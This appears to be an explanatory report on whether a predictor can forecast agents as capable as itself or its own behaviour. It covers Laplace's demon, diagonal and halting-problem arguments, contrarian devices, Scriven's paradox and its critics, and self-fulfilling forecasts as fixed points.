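# Can a predictor forecast agents as capable as itself, or its own future?

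## What it means to predict an agent, and what "level" means

Debates about the limits of prediction usually start from a claim that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace made in 1814. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) describes an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and can analyse all this information. For it "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence but had come closest in astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and correctly predicted that it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and predicted that it would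 pass closest to the sun near the beginning of April 1759.

Unlike comets, people and some machines respond to forecasts about themselves, and Laplace's intelligence would have to forecast them too. If it is part of the world it forecasts, it must also predict its own calculations and announcements. There are several arguments from philosophy, the theory of computation and game theory that a predictor in this position must fail somewhere, however much it knows. In this report, a predictor is any person, machine or program that states what another system, or itself, will do. The target is the system whose behaviour it forecasts.

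### Predictors inside and outside the world

Laplace's claim rests on determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines a deterministic world as one in which, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes how they go afterwards. This is a claim about laws, not about what anyone can know. A deterministic world may contain nobody able to predict it, and parts of a nondeterministic world could be highly predictable. According to the encyclopedia, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all" for finite agents inside the world.

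A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer carries out mechanically. It is a simple model of determinism because the same program with the same input gives the same output. A program is also text, so one program can take another program's text, or its own, as input. Much of the mathematics of prediction depends on this.

An external predictor is an imagined observer outside the world, whose forecasts affect nothing in it. Ismael notes in *The Open Universe* that cosmologists customarily pretend to view the universe from outside in this way. An embedded predictor is part of the world it forecasts, and its forecasts are events there, such as ink on paper or current in a wire. Every real predictor is embedded. In artificial intelligence research, the usual mathematical model of a learning agent separates the agent from its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*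 (2025) replaces the environment with a "universe" that contains the agent. The agent is then uncertain about its own behaviour as well as its surroundings, and other agents in that universe may be forecasting it while it forecasts them.

A predictor inside the world has trouble meeting Laplace's first requirement, complete knowledge of the present. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) argues that, in a world that obeys Newton's laws, a list of past events never settles whether a later event will happen, because something not on the list may intervene. To derive the future, a predictor must also know that its list is complete, and an embedded predictor could gather facts forever without learning this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary stays outdoors one night because a bright star has caught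 her eye. The starlight entered the solar system only a day earlier, so even the full state of the solar system a month before did not settle what she would do.

This argument is evidence against the possibility of being certain about everything. It barely affects forecasts like Clairaut's, because an astronomer can accept being wrong if an unknown star turns up.

### Kinds of forecast

A claim that "prediction is impossible" is hard to assess without knowing whether it refers to exact or probabilistic forecasts. An exact forecast names one outcome, while a probabilistic forecast gives the chance of each possible outcome. A single event seldom refutes a probabilistic forecast. For example, rain doesn't show that a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain was wrong. A target can be easy to forecast in probabilities even when it can't be forecast exactly. If a person tosses a fair coin to choose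 between tea and coffee, nobody can reliably predict which they will drink, but a forecast of 50 per cent for each is correct.

It also matters whether a forecast is revealed, meaning that the target learns it before acting, or secret, meaning that the target does not learn it. Ismael points out that someone who predicts how colder weather will affect the tides in New Zealand can ignore the prediction's own effect on the tides. Election forecasts are different because publishing them influences who votes, and people who trade shares act on each other's predictions. The extreme case is a contrarian device, a system built to do the opposite of whatever someone forecasts for it, and philosophers dispute what such a device proves. The predictor cannot always keep a forecast secret, because a target with the same information and enough computing power can work it out without being told.

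The last distinction is between forecasting one target and having a single method that forecasts every target in a class. Suppose a person will either vote tomorrow or stay at home. If one predictor always answers "vote" and another always answers "stay at home", one of them must be right, so no theorem can show that every predictor will be wrong about this person. Many of the mathematical limits on prediction show only that no single method is right about every member of a class. Each member may still be predictable by some method.

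### Four measures of level

The claim that no predictor can forecast agents "as capable as itself" requires a measure of capability. The literature uses at least four, and this report calls all of them "level."

One is information, meaning what the predictor knows about the target and its circumstances. Laplace gives an example in which the target stays the same and information alone changes the forecast. Of three urns, one holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones, and somebody is about to draw from urn C. A person who knows nothing more should put the chance of a black ball at one third. Someone who knows that urn A holds white balls should put it at one half, and someone who knows that A and B both do can be certain that the ball will be black.

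A predictor must also be fast enough, because a forecast that arrives after the event is useless. If it runs an exact copy of the target, step by step and at the target's own pace, it will finish no sooner than the target does. To finish earlier, it needs a faster machine or a shortcut. Clairaut had a shortcut, because the equations of gravitation let him calculate decades of a comet's motion in less time than the comet took, though the calculations were immense. A usable shortcut may not exist for every target. *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a post on a blog about the theory of computing, raises the possibility of a method that needs 2^(2^100) × log T steps to look T days ahead. The number of steps grows very slowly with T, but the fixed multiplier is so large that nobody would ever see a result.

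A predictor's level can also mean the length of its program. The corresponding measure for a target is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces its behaviour. Theorems that compare the two lengths establish limits on what short predictors can do with complex sequences. Program length has little to do with speed, since a supercomputer can run ten lines of code and an old desktop can run ten million.

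The most abstract measure is the class of problems a system can compute with unlimited time and memory. A laptop and a supercomputer are equal by this measure, because each can eventually compute whatever the other can. Differences appear only with hypothetical machines that are given the answers to problems no ordinary program can solve.

A predictor can be above its target on one measure and below it on another. For example, a slow card player who has glimpsed a quick opponent's hand has more information but less speed. The slow player may predict the opponent's next card correctly with a minute to think, but fail with only a second. Whether this counts as predicting a superior depends on the measure, so a theorem about one measure does not automatically apply to another.

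### The diagonal argument

Most of the impossibility proofs use the diagonal argument, which takes any given predictor and builds a target that looks up its forecast and does the opposite. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) explains this with a table of three rows and a missing row, and the same layout works for forecasts. Suppose three predictors each forecast whether three targets will switch a lamp on (1) or leave it off (0). A fourth target then takes over the three places in turn. In place 1 it does the opposite of what predictor 1 forecast for that place, and it does the same with predictor 2 in place 2 and predictor 3 in place 3.

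| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor 1 | **0** | 0 | 1 |
| Predictor 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| Predictor 3 | 1 | 0 | **0** |
| What the fourth target does | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each predictor is right about the fourth target in two places and wrong in one, the entry in bold. Predictor 2 can't fix its error by revising its forecast once it learns of the fourth target, because the fourth target depends on the revised entry. Adding more predictors doesn't help either because, as Higuchi observes of the general case, each new row is tested at its own diagonal entry.

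The argument depends on three conditions, and replies to it generally dispute one of them. The target must be able to obtain or compute the forecast in time to act on it. It must have at least two possible behaviours, because a target with only one is trivial to predict. And it must belong to the class the predictor was supposed to cover, or a wrong forecast doesn't count against the predictor. The argument doesn't have to use the diagonal itself. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, by Yanofsky, shows that any pattern of changes works as long as it alters at least one entry in every row. The paper fits many results into this scheme, including Georg Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members and the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"), and treats them all as limitations rather than real paradoxes.

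The most important member of the family for prediction is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. If some program H could do this, one could write a program q that takes the text of a program p and runs H to find out whether p would stop when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, q loops forever; if H outputs no, q stops at once. When q is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop, which is impossible, so H cannot exist. In the table, every program has a row, the same programs head the columns as inputs, and each entry records whether the program in that row stops on that input. The behaviour of q flips every entry on the diagonal, so q cannot have a row, yet it must have one because it is a program. Here H is the predictor, and q is the target that runs H and does the opposite of what H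 predicts.

Textbooks give Alan Turing's 1936 paper slightly too much credit for this proof. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the familiar proof there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he asked whether a given program will keep producing digits forever. His diagonal argument lists the infinite digit sequences that programs can produce, then flips the nth digit of each nth sequence to build a sequence missing from the list. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential version in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

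A predictor that simply runs the target will eventually detect that it has stopped, if it does, and can also recognise when it has entered an exactly repeating loop. According to Hamkins and Nenu, the difficulty lies entirely with programs that neither stop nor repeat themselves, such as a search through larger and larger numbers for one that doesn't exist. No method can tell in every such case that the search will never end.

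In another respect the result is very general, because the same proof works for practically any notion of computation. A machine with an oracle, a device that supplies the answers to the ordinary halting problem, could forecast whether any ordinary program stops. But one can build a new q out of machines with this oracle, and the predictor fails on these machines exactly as before. Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing's own problem about endless digits is strictly harder than the halting problem, so even a machine with this oracle can't solve it. If level means the class of problems a machine can compute, a predictor may be able to forecast everything below its own level, but raising its level never enables it to forecast its equals.

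### Fixed points

A fixed point of a function g is a value b for which g(b) = b. In forecasting, a fixed point is a forecast that remains correct after everyone has reacted to it. For example, if a notice forecasting x swimmers at a beach draws 90 − x/2 swimmers, then a forecast of 60 is a fixed point, because 90 − 60/2 = 60.

Fixed points and diagonal arguments are two sides of one calculation, which goes back to the mathematician F. William Lawvere. Let E(a, x) be the entry in row a and column x of a table like the one above, and let g be the rule by which a target turns a forecast into behaviour. The target's behaviour in column x is then h(x) = g(E(x, x)). If some predictor, in row a, forecasts this behaviour correctly in every column, then it does so in column a as well, and therefore

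E(a, a) = h(a) = g(E(a, a)).

So the forecast E(a, a) is a fixed point of g. When g swaps 0 and 1, it has no fixed point, so no such predictor can exist. When g does have one, as in the beach example, this proof of impossibility doesn't apply. The predictor still has to find the fixed point, so success isn't guaranteed. But much depends on how the target reacts to the forecast, and doing the opposite is only one way people and machines respond to what others expect of them.

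These definitions leave open whether a predictor can forecast agents at or above its own level on any of the four measures, and whether it can forecast itself. In self-prediction, the target has exactly the same information, speed, program length and class of computable problems as the predictor. The forecast is also hard to keep secret from the target, because the part that makes it and the part that acts belong to the same system.

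## A device that does the opposite of any forecast

Ismael's example of a contrarian device is a box with a red light and a green light. Somebody types in a forecast of which light the box will flash, and it flashes the other one. Ismael points out that the box is a mundane machine with two possible inputs and two possible outputs. It doesn't need free will or an understanding of what a forecast is, and people could build one on a tabletop under Newton's deterministic laws. Yet a predictor who knew everything about the box and the rest of the world could not type in a correct forecast.

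Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. In the revealed version, the target learns the forecast from the predictor, as the box does. In a version Michael Scriven published in 1965, the target has the predictor's information and works out the forecast itself.

### A forecast that the target reads

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the revealed version to an equation. At time t0 somebody asks a system S1 to predict what another system, S2, will do. S2 might be a voter in a referendum, who will choose between 0 and 1 at a later time t2. S1 has to state its forecast in between, at t1, by printing 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. Call the printed number P and the later action A. S1 succeeds if

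P = A.

Now suppose that S2 sees the slip before t2 and always does the opposite of what it reads, so that A = not-P. Putting this into the first equation gives

P = not-P,

which has no solution. If S1 prints 0, S2 does 1, and if S1 prints 1, S2 does 0. The rule by which S2 reacts has no fixed point. A different rule would give a different result. If S2 obediently did whatever the slip said, either forecast would come true.

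More data or computing power would not help S1, because Rummens and Cuypers already allow it infinitely precise information about the world at t0 and unlimited computing power. They also have it print 0 by default if it finds no solution. Anyone who knows the set-up can then work out that S1 will print 0 and S2 will do 1. S1 can work this out too, but it still can't print a correct forecast, because if it printed 1, S2 would do 0.

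A faster S1 would not help either. It would finish its calculations earlier between t0 and t1, but it must still print its forecast at t1, and S2 then only has to read one digit and reverse it. Ismael makes the same point about the box, arguing that the order of causes is what matters and that a predictor cannot get ahead of a device that receives its forecast.

### A forecast that the target works out

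A predictor can reveal a forecast without announcing it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes an insurance agent who reads a driver's record and immediately rejects the application. The driver can tell that the agent expects another accident, and may drive more carefully because of it. Scriven then considers a chooser who lacks even this clue, but suspects that somebody has made a forecast and tries to reconstruct it from what that person knows.

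Scriven thought this case far more damaging to the idea that behaviour is predictable in principle, because "secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Psychologists had long accepted that announcing a forecast can spoil it, but they could easily avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret. Secrecy doesn't help against someone who can reconstruct the forecast.

The proof involves a rational predictor, P, who has to infer what a chooser, C, will do from a body of information, I. This information includes general laws as well as particular facts. Scriven sets three conditions:

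1. C chooses rationally among two or more alternatives, is able to do any of them, and must do one.
2. C wants to falsify P's forecast, and wants this more than any particular alternative.
3. C knows that I is P's information, and can calculate whatever follows from it about the choice before the time comes to choose.

The second condition has an exact form. Let ūᵢ be the value to C of doing alternative i when P has predicted it, and let u be the extra value of doing something that P has not predicted. Then C is contrarian if

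u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ.

Suppose C values tea at 5, coffee at 3, and surprising P at an additional 4. If P predicts tea, C does better by choosing coffee, which is then worth 7. If P predicts coffee, C does better by choosing tea, which is then worth 9. Either way, C prefers the drink P didn't predict.

Suppose, for contradiction, that I implies that C will choose tea, and that C really will. P is rational and accepts I, so P predicts tea. C knows what information P has, draws the same conclusion from it, and so knows that P predicts tea. C therefore chooses coffee, which contradicts the assumption. So I either implies no particular choice or implies a wrong one, which means some of I is false. Even if P has all the knowledge about C that anyone could have, that knowledge implies no forecast of C's choice, because knowledge contains no falsehoods.

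Scriven compares the result with Kurt Gödel's theorem in logic. Mathematicians can always strengthen a system of axioms to prove a statement it previously left unproved, but the stronger system leaves another statement unproved. Similarly, new information about C makes some new forecasts possible and others impossible.

One objection is that the proof assumes without proof that C is free to defy the forecast. On this view, if P really knew everything about C, C would have to do what P predicted. Scriven answers with an experiment. A predictor guesses whether Scriven will turn left or right and announces the guess, and Scriven turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching an all-knowing predictor's forecast. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess has matched the forecast for its round is 1 in 1,024. So Scriven has almost certainly heard the all-knowing predictor's forecast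 at least once, and defied it.

#### Random choice

A chooser who only wants to be hard to predict can toss a coin, or use a quantum device if coins seem too predictable. With n alternatives, this limits P's chance of success to 1 in n. Scriven accepts this but considers it a weaker result, since it makes a person only as unpredictable as the best randomiser available. C also does better by working out the forecast and choosing something else. A chooser who randomises still does the predicted thing one time in n, so working out the forecast gains C an extra u/n on average. This gain falls from half the value of a surprise with two alternatives to a hundredth with a hundred.

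Randomising is safer if C isn't sure what P knows. Scriven points out that C can err by overestimating P as well as by underestimating P. If C credits P with more data than P has, C may avoid a forecast that P never made and do exactly what P did predict. Having more alternatives also protects C. In a Cold War example, the United States has enough missile defences to protect one area properly, and would stop 75 per cent of attacks there. If the Soviet Union is choosing between two cities, the defence has a 37.5 per cent chance of success. With three more cities on the list, the chance falls to 15 per cent.

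Random choice also suggests an objection to the theorem. A forecast that C will choose tea with a probability of 50 per cent seems to hold even if C learns of it, so the theorem may rule out only exact forecasts. Scriven replies that C can falsify statistical forecasts just as easily. If P forecasts that C will choose from the first half of the list r per cent of the time, C can do so (100 − r) per cent of the time.

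This reply is not convincing. When r is 50, C's rule also gives 50, and the forecast is right. C could aim for some other frequency, such as 70 per cent, but would need a long series of choices to refute the forecast, and the theorem concerns a single choice.

#### Other observers

A third person who watches both P and C seems to be in a stronger position, because this observer could find out what P will forecast and then expect C to avoid it. Scriven has two answers. One is that C may want to falsify the observer's forecast too, and may know what the observer knows. But a chooser with n alternatives can falsify at most n − 1 different forecasts. If one person predicts that the box will show red and another predicts green, one of them must be right.

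The other answer is that the observer learns only what C will not do. If C has a hundred alternatives, the observer still knows very little about what C will do, but if there are only two, the observer can work out which one C will take. For example, once somebody has typed "green" into the box, a bystander who can see the keyboard knows that the red light will flash.

### How much calculation each side can finish

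In 1966 Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, argued that the proof depends on an unstated premise about how much calculation P and C have to do. They agreed that P cannot escape by reversing its forecast at the last moment, since C duplicates whichever forecast P settles on.

P's failure is interesting only if P is as good as a predictor can be. If P fails because it runs out of time, a faster predictor might still succeed. So P must be able to do enough calculation to finish predicting C. C is certain to defy the forecast only if it can do enough calculation to finish duplicating P's work. But P has to predict C's calculation and C has to duplicate P's, so each needs to do more calculation as the other does more. Lewis and Richardson find no reason to believe that both can finish, an assumption they call the Compatibility Premise.

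For example, P tries to predict whether C will have tea or coffee, and C tries to do the opposite of what P predicts. Each traces the other's calculation, using one step for each of the other's steps, and then needs one more step to act on the result. If C runs out of steps, C has tea out of habit, and if P runs out, P guesses "tea". To finish, P needs at least one more step than C has, and C needs at least one more than P has, so they can't both finish.

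| P's steps | C's steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | 1,000 | C runs out and has tea. P has traced this and correctly predicts tea. |
| 1,001 | 1,002 | P runs out and guesses tea. C has traced this and has coffee. |
| 1,001 | 1,001 | Both run out. P guesses tea, C has tea, and P is right by luck. |

Without a limit on steps, neither P nor C would ever get a result, because each would be tracing the other and waiting for it to finish.

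Shortcuts that let both sides finish would still lead to a contradiction. Suppose each side needs only 10 steps plus half as many as the other side has. If both have 20, both have exactly enough. P would then calculate a forecast without error from complete and true information, and C would make that forecast false. Lewis and Richardson conclude that Scriven has really proved that the Compatibility Premise is false.

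Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to accept by accident, because the statement that both sides can do enough calculation is ambiguous. For any chooser there could be a predictor with enough calculating power, and for any predictor there could be a chooser with enough. But it doesn't follow that any one pair could both have enough against each other. Lewis and Richardson therefore accept that every possible predictor would fail against some possible chooser. They deny that any single chooser would defeat every possible predictor, which is what an "essential" unpredictability in human behaviour would require.

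Scriven could try to avoid the problem by giving C no limit, so that C can delay its choice until it finishes calculating. Lewis and Richardson reply that P could then be unlimited too. If either finished, the other could finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So if the premise is false, both must calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that an endless calculation is possible even in principle.

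Rummens and Cuypers believe that the paradox does not depend on speed. If both sides are finite, one can stipulate that the target is faster. Each predictor inside the world then has at least one target that defeats it, so none can predict everything. If both sides can do infinitely many steps in a finite time, the forecast flips endlessly between 0 and 1, and S1 falls back on its default, which is wrong.

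The predictor succeeds only if it is infinitely fast and the target is not. Rummens and Cuypers call this combination arbitrary. They add that, against a very fast target, the predictor would be waiting until the target no longer has time to react, which is hardly prediction. To avoid this, they fix the deadline t1 in advance, so that the target has a definite interval to respond before t2.

This settles the revealed version, where the target only has to read a slip of paper, but it is less decisive for Scriven's version, where the target has to duplicate a calculation that may be very long. If P and C are equally fast and start together, C gets more steps, because P has to stop at 11.59 and C can go on until noon. But a predictor twice as fast as C would have almost twice as many steps by 11.59 as C has by noon. In the tea and coffee example, that predictor would finish the calculation and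 C would not. The argument therefore still works against a predictor no faster than its target, but it does not establish what Scriven wanted, a chooser whom no predictor could forecast.

### Where the paradox comes from

The box seems paradoxical only if we accept Laplace's claim, which implies that an all-knowing intelligence in a deterministic world should be able to say which light will come on. Philosophers disagree about where this reasoning goes wrong.

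#### Inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers attribute the failure to the predictor being part of the world it predicts. They compare S1 with an external predictor, whose forecast they call P*. The past fixes both S1's printed forecast, P, and S2's action, A. The external predictor's task, P* = A, adds one equation and one unknown, and it always has a solution. If S1 prints 0 by default, S2 will do 1, and the external predictor correctly forecasts 1. S1's task, P = A, is harder because it adds an equation but no unknown. The past has already fixed both P and A, and they may not agree.

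Rummens and Cuypers use the same comparison to correct Scriven's conclusion. The information may well logically imply that C will have coffee, but P can't carry out the derivation, as a physical process in the same world as C, and still get a true result. No one could build a box that defies an external forecast, either. Such a forecast is a correct description of what the box will do, so the box would have to do the opposite of what it does.

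Most prediction from inside the world escapes this problem because, like a forecast of the tides, it has no noticeable effect on its target.

Drawing the line between inside and outside is a problem because, in the revealed version, being part of the world is not enough to make a prediction fail. The forecast also has to reach the target. In the default case, S1 prints 0 but has correctly predicted internally that S2 will do 1. That prediction is a state of a physical machine in the same world as S2, and it would become false only if S1 put it on the slip.

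#### The total state of the world

Ismael rejects the earlier assumption that a predictor inside the world could have Laplace's information. Such a predictor never learns that its list of facts is complete, and relativity makes the problem worse. Nothing travels faster than light, so a forecast made at 11.59 cannot take account of influences that have not yet reached the predictor but will arrive by noon.

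According to Ismael, a predictor with the total state of the world would in effect have information from the future, and giving that information to the box would create something like time travel. In the grandfather puzzle, a time traveller sets out to kill their own grandfather before he has children. Something has to go wrong, such as the gun jamming, or there would be a contradiction. In a world with all-knowing predictors and boxes that do the opposite of any forecast, such accidents would have to keep happening, arranged from the beginning of time. No predictor in the world can have the total state, so the accidents are unnecessary.

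This explains why Laplace's intelligence could not live among us, but not why predictors fail with the box. Someone with ordinary knowledge of the wiring can say what the box will do with any input, and ignorance of distant starlight hardly matters. Ismael also gives an explanation that fits the box better, which is that the forecast is one of the causes of the flash. To simulate the box, a predictor needs to know what input the box will receive, but that input is the result of the simulation.

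#### Laws as summaries

Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* raises a different objection to Ismael's argument. A predictor who cannot know the total state of the world might still guess it correctly. Calculating from this guess and the true laws should then give the right colour, but the box will flash the other one anyway. Dorst also describes a very simple world of square cells, like those in John Conway's mathematical game Life, with clearly labelled edges. An inhabitant could seemingly visit every cell and work out the world's complete state at some past moment.

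Dorst prefers a solution that Ismael proposed in a 2016 book and later gave up. Some philosophers think that laws of nature govern events. Others, known as Humeans after David Hume, think that laws only summarise patterns in the whole history of the world. The solution uses the second view, on which that history includes the forecast and the flash. Suppose a predictor has the right facts about the past, derives "red" from what it takes to be the laws, and enters this forecast, but the box flashes green. Then the predictor did not have the true laws, because no true summary of this history would give "red".

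Dorst compares this to guessing which melody a pianist is playing when each guess is made by adding a note to the melody. The added note changes the melody, and someone could choose which note stands for which guess so that every guess is wrong.

If laws govern events, by contrast, they are already in place when the predictor makes its guess, and Dorst thinks this makes the predictor's failure a mystery. In one example, a researcher called Avi guesses the laws and a past state of the world. Trey, a jealous colleague, plans to calculate from Avi's guess what a contrarian device will do and to feed the result to the device. If Trey does this without mistakes, Avi's guess must be wrong, however often Avi revises it. Trey's mood is therefore evidence about the laws of physics, which is strange, and Avi has a reason to improve it by baking Trey some cookies.

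Dorst acknowledges that the Humean solution also needs a theory of time in which the future does not yet exist, since otherwise the summary would already be complete when the predictor made its guess. Such theories fit badly with modern physics. There also seems to be an explanation of Avi's trouble that assumes less. Trey's calculation is one of the events that Trey has to calculate, because its result goes into the device. Even if Avi's guess is perfect, Trey can't correctly calculate the device's colour and also type in the result. This is true whatever laws are. *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* (Garrett and Joaquin, 2021) argues that the impossibility needs no explanation. Dorst finds the case compelling and agrees that we can't demand an explanation, but argues that we should still prefer to have one.

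#### Uncomputability

The philosopher Victor Gijsbers traces the paradox to the halting problem. In the halting proof, the program q does the opposite of what its tester outputs, just as the box does the opposite of its forecast. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, agrees with Gijsbers and adds Karl Popper's argument that once the target's behaviour depends on the predictor's, the two form a single system, so the predictor is trying to predict itself.

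Rummens has replied that the paradox also arises where everything is decidable. The default case supports this, since a short calculation shows that S1 will print 0 and S2 will do 1. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, further objects that the halting problem is hard only because a program may run forever. Anyone can find out what a program does in its first trillion steps by running it for that long. The box flashes its light at a known time, so the difficulty doesn't arise. The box and the halting problem share the diagonal argument. With two forecasts and two lights, that argument shows that the task is impossible even though nothing in it is uncomputable.

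#### Nothing wrong with determinism

Syrakos thinks the paradox teaches us nothing about determinism. One example is a row of five dominoes. A push topples the first, and each one knocks over the next. A heavy block fits into either of two slots near the last domino. In the nearer slot the block props that domino up, and in the farther slot it lets the domino fall. The predictor has to forecast what will happen to the last domino, and it gives its forecast by placing the block. The nearer slot means "it will fall", and the farther slot means "it will stand".

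The predictor can't get this right. Syrakos suggests describing the task without mentioning prediction: place the block so that it props up the last domino and the domino falls, or so that it doesn't and the domino stands. Nobody would be surprised that this is impossible. The predictor is stuck because the dominoes are entirely predictable. People chose what each slot means, and the meanings they chose conflict with how dominoes behave. A three-line program that takes a prediction of its output as input and prints the opposite works the same way.

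This seems right about determinism. If so, contrarian devices don't show that the future is open. But the limit on prediction remains. Pollsters and economists publish forecasts to the people they are forecasting, and they cannot always control the effect of the announcement. If the audience reacts as the dominoes do, no announcement will be correct, although an outsider could predict everything that happens. The diagnosis also fits Scriven's version less easily, because the predictor there doesn't have to touch the target or send it a signal.

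### Forecasts in sealed envelopes

If the problem in the revealed version comes from handing over the forecast, the predictor can keep the forecast secret until the target has acted. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that the predictor could write it down and seal it in an envelope. Suppose that the box flashes green at noon if nobody has typed anything in. The predictor writes "green", seals the envelope at 11.59 and opens it after noon. The forecast is correct, and witnesses can confirm that the predictor made it in advance.

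A cryptographic commitment does the same job without an envelope. The predictor combines the forecast with a long random number, scrambles them by a public method, and publishes the resulting string. In practice, nobody can recover the forecast from the string, and the predictor can't later find a different forecast that produces the same string. After the target has acted, the predictor reveals the forecast and the random number, and anyone can check them by repeating the scrambling.

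Neither method would stop Scriven's chooser, who has the predictor's information and reconstructs the forecast from it without opening the envelope or breaking the code. Hiding the forecast from this chooser helps only if the predictor knows something the chooser doesn't, or can finish a calculation the chooser can't.

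## Forecasts that come true although people read them

A published forecast can still be correct even if people react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described, and so make itself wrong (recounted in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*). In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani disputed this for price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon disputed it for election polls in another paper. They accepted that people react to published forecasts, but showed that a forecaster can sometimes choose a number that will be correct once people have reacted to it.

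### A curve that has to cross a line

Let p be the share of the vote that a pollster publishes for a candidate, and let R(p) be the share that the candidate then receives. The published forecast is correct if

R(p) = p,

so a correct public forecast is a fixed point of R. The 1954 result is that at least one exists whenever R is continuous, which means that the result never jumps when the forecast changes slightly.

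Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a drawing of a square. The published share runs along the bottom and the resulting share up the side, both from 0 to 1. The two shares are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The voters' reaction is a curve that runs from the left edge to the right edge. Because the left edge lies on or above the diagonal and the right edge lies on or below it, an unbroken curve that stays inside the square must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that point is correct. For forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods, the same conclusion follows from a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

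Suppose that some voters drift away from a candidate who seems to be winning, so that

R(p) = 0.62 − 0.2p.

If the pollster publishes 0.60, the candidate gets 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50, and the poll is wrong by ten percentage points. To find the forecast that will be correct once published, the pollster solves p = 0.62 − 0.2p, which gives p = 0.62/1.2, or about 0.517.

The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues distinguish an underdog effect, in which voters move towards the trailing party, from a bandwagon effect, in which they move towards the leader. Researchers disagree about how strong either effect is.

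The result is the same even if the voters can work out the forecast for themselves, because the calculation already assumes that they know it. Scriven's chooser could defeat a predictor this way only because the chooser wanted above all to prove the forecast wrong, whereas these voters are merely inclined to go against it.

Votes come in whole numbers, so a real result can't vary continuously. This hardly matters with 1,000 voters, since a forecast of 517 votes leads to a calculated result of 516.6, which rounds to 517. But it matters a great deal when there is only one voter, because a voter who always defies the forecast is a contrarian device.

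### When the reaction jumps

The proof also fails if voters care about who is ahead rather than by how much. Suppose the candidate's supporters worry and turn out in force when a poll gives the candidate one half or less, and the result is 0.55. When the poll gives more than one half, they think the race is won and stay at home, and the result is 0.45. No forecast is then correct, because these are the only two possible results and forecasting either one produces the other. On the drawing, the curve jumps across the diagonal at one half without touching it, and the electorate behaves like the box with two lights.

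Real reactions can jump in this way. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin that students' actual chance of graduating changes abruptly at the cut-off.

The error can be small even when there is no fixed point. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or less, and one point below it otherwise. Every forecast is therefore off by exactly one point. The box's predictor does worse because it can give only two forecasts, and either one would be completely wrong.

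### A book that its subject reads

A revealed forecast could describe much more than a vote share. In *Actions, predictions, and books of life* (1968), the philosopher Alvin Goldman imagines finding an old library book called "Alvin I. Goldman" (the story is reprinted in Futility Closet's *Future Perfect*, 2012). The book describes his childhood accurately, and its entry for the present moment, 3:03 p.m., reports that he is reading it. He decides to prove the book wrong and turns to an entry for eighteen minutes later, which reads "He is reading this sentence." He closes the book to avoid reading the sentence at that time.

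Goldman then reopens the book at an earlier passage, which seems safe, and gets lost in a memory. Afterwards, Goldman remembers the entry as being for 3.19, sees that it is already 3.21, and concludes that the book was wrong. While checking, Goldman comes across the sentence. The entry was for 3.21, and the clock still shows 3.21.

The book is a fixed point because its contents stay true after its subject reads them. The story contains no contradiction, so a deterministic world could contain true predictions that people read about themselves and still look much like ours. From this resemblance Goldman infers that the real world "may also be determined", but he doesn't claim that the story proves determinism.

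But the book is right only because its reader confuses two times. A reader with an alarm clock and a note of the right time would have made the entry false, so the book's author would have had to write something else. If the reader is determined to falsify every entry and able to do it, there may be nothing true to write. Broadview Press' *Free Will* (2011), a note to a philosophy textbook, makes this point with a perverse character called Fred Schmidlap, for whom nobody can write a correct book. Other people can read their own books without making them wrong, as long as the predictions don't provoke them into doing something else.

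Rummens and Cuypers fault Goldman for blaming the failure of such predictions on the predictor's ignorance, since complete knowledge doesn't help if the reader does the opposite of whatever is predicted. They conjecture that people in a deterministic world have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over the forecasts they learn about themselves. If so, the book in Goldman's story comes true because its reader tries to defy it and fails.

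### More than one correct forecast

When people follow a forecast instead of leaning against it, the curve can meet the diagonal several times. Suppose a newspaper publishes p, the share of a bank's customers who will withdraw their savings this week, and the share who then do so is

R(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If the newspaper forecasts that nobody will withdraw money, nobody does. If it forecasts that everybody will, everybody does, and if it forecasts that half will, half do. All three forecasts are correct. Even if the newspaper knew everything about the customers, it couldn't work out from that which forecast to publish, and its choice decides whether the bank survives.

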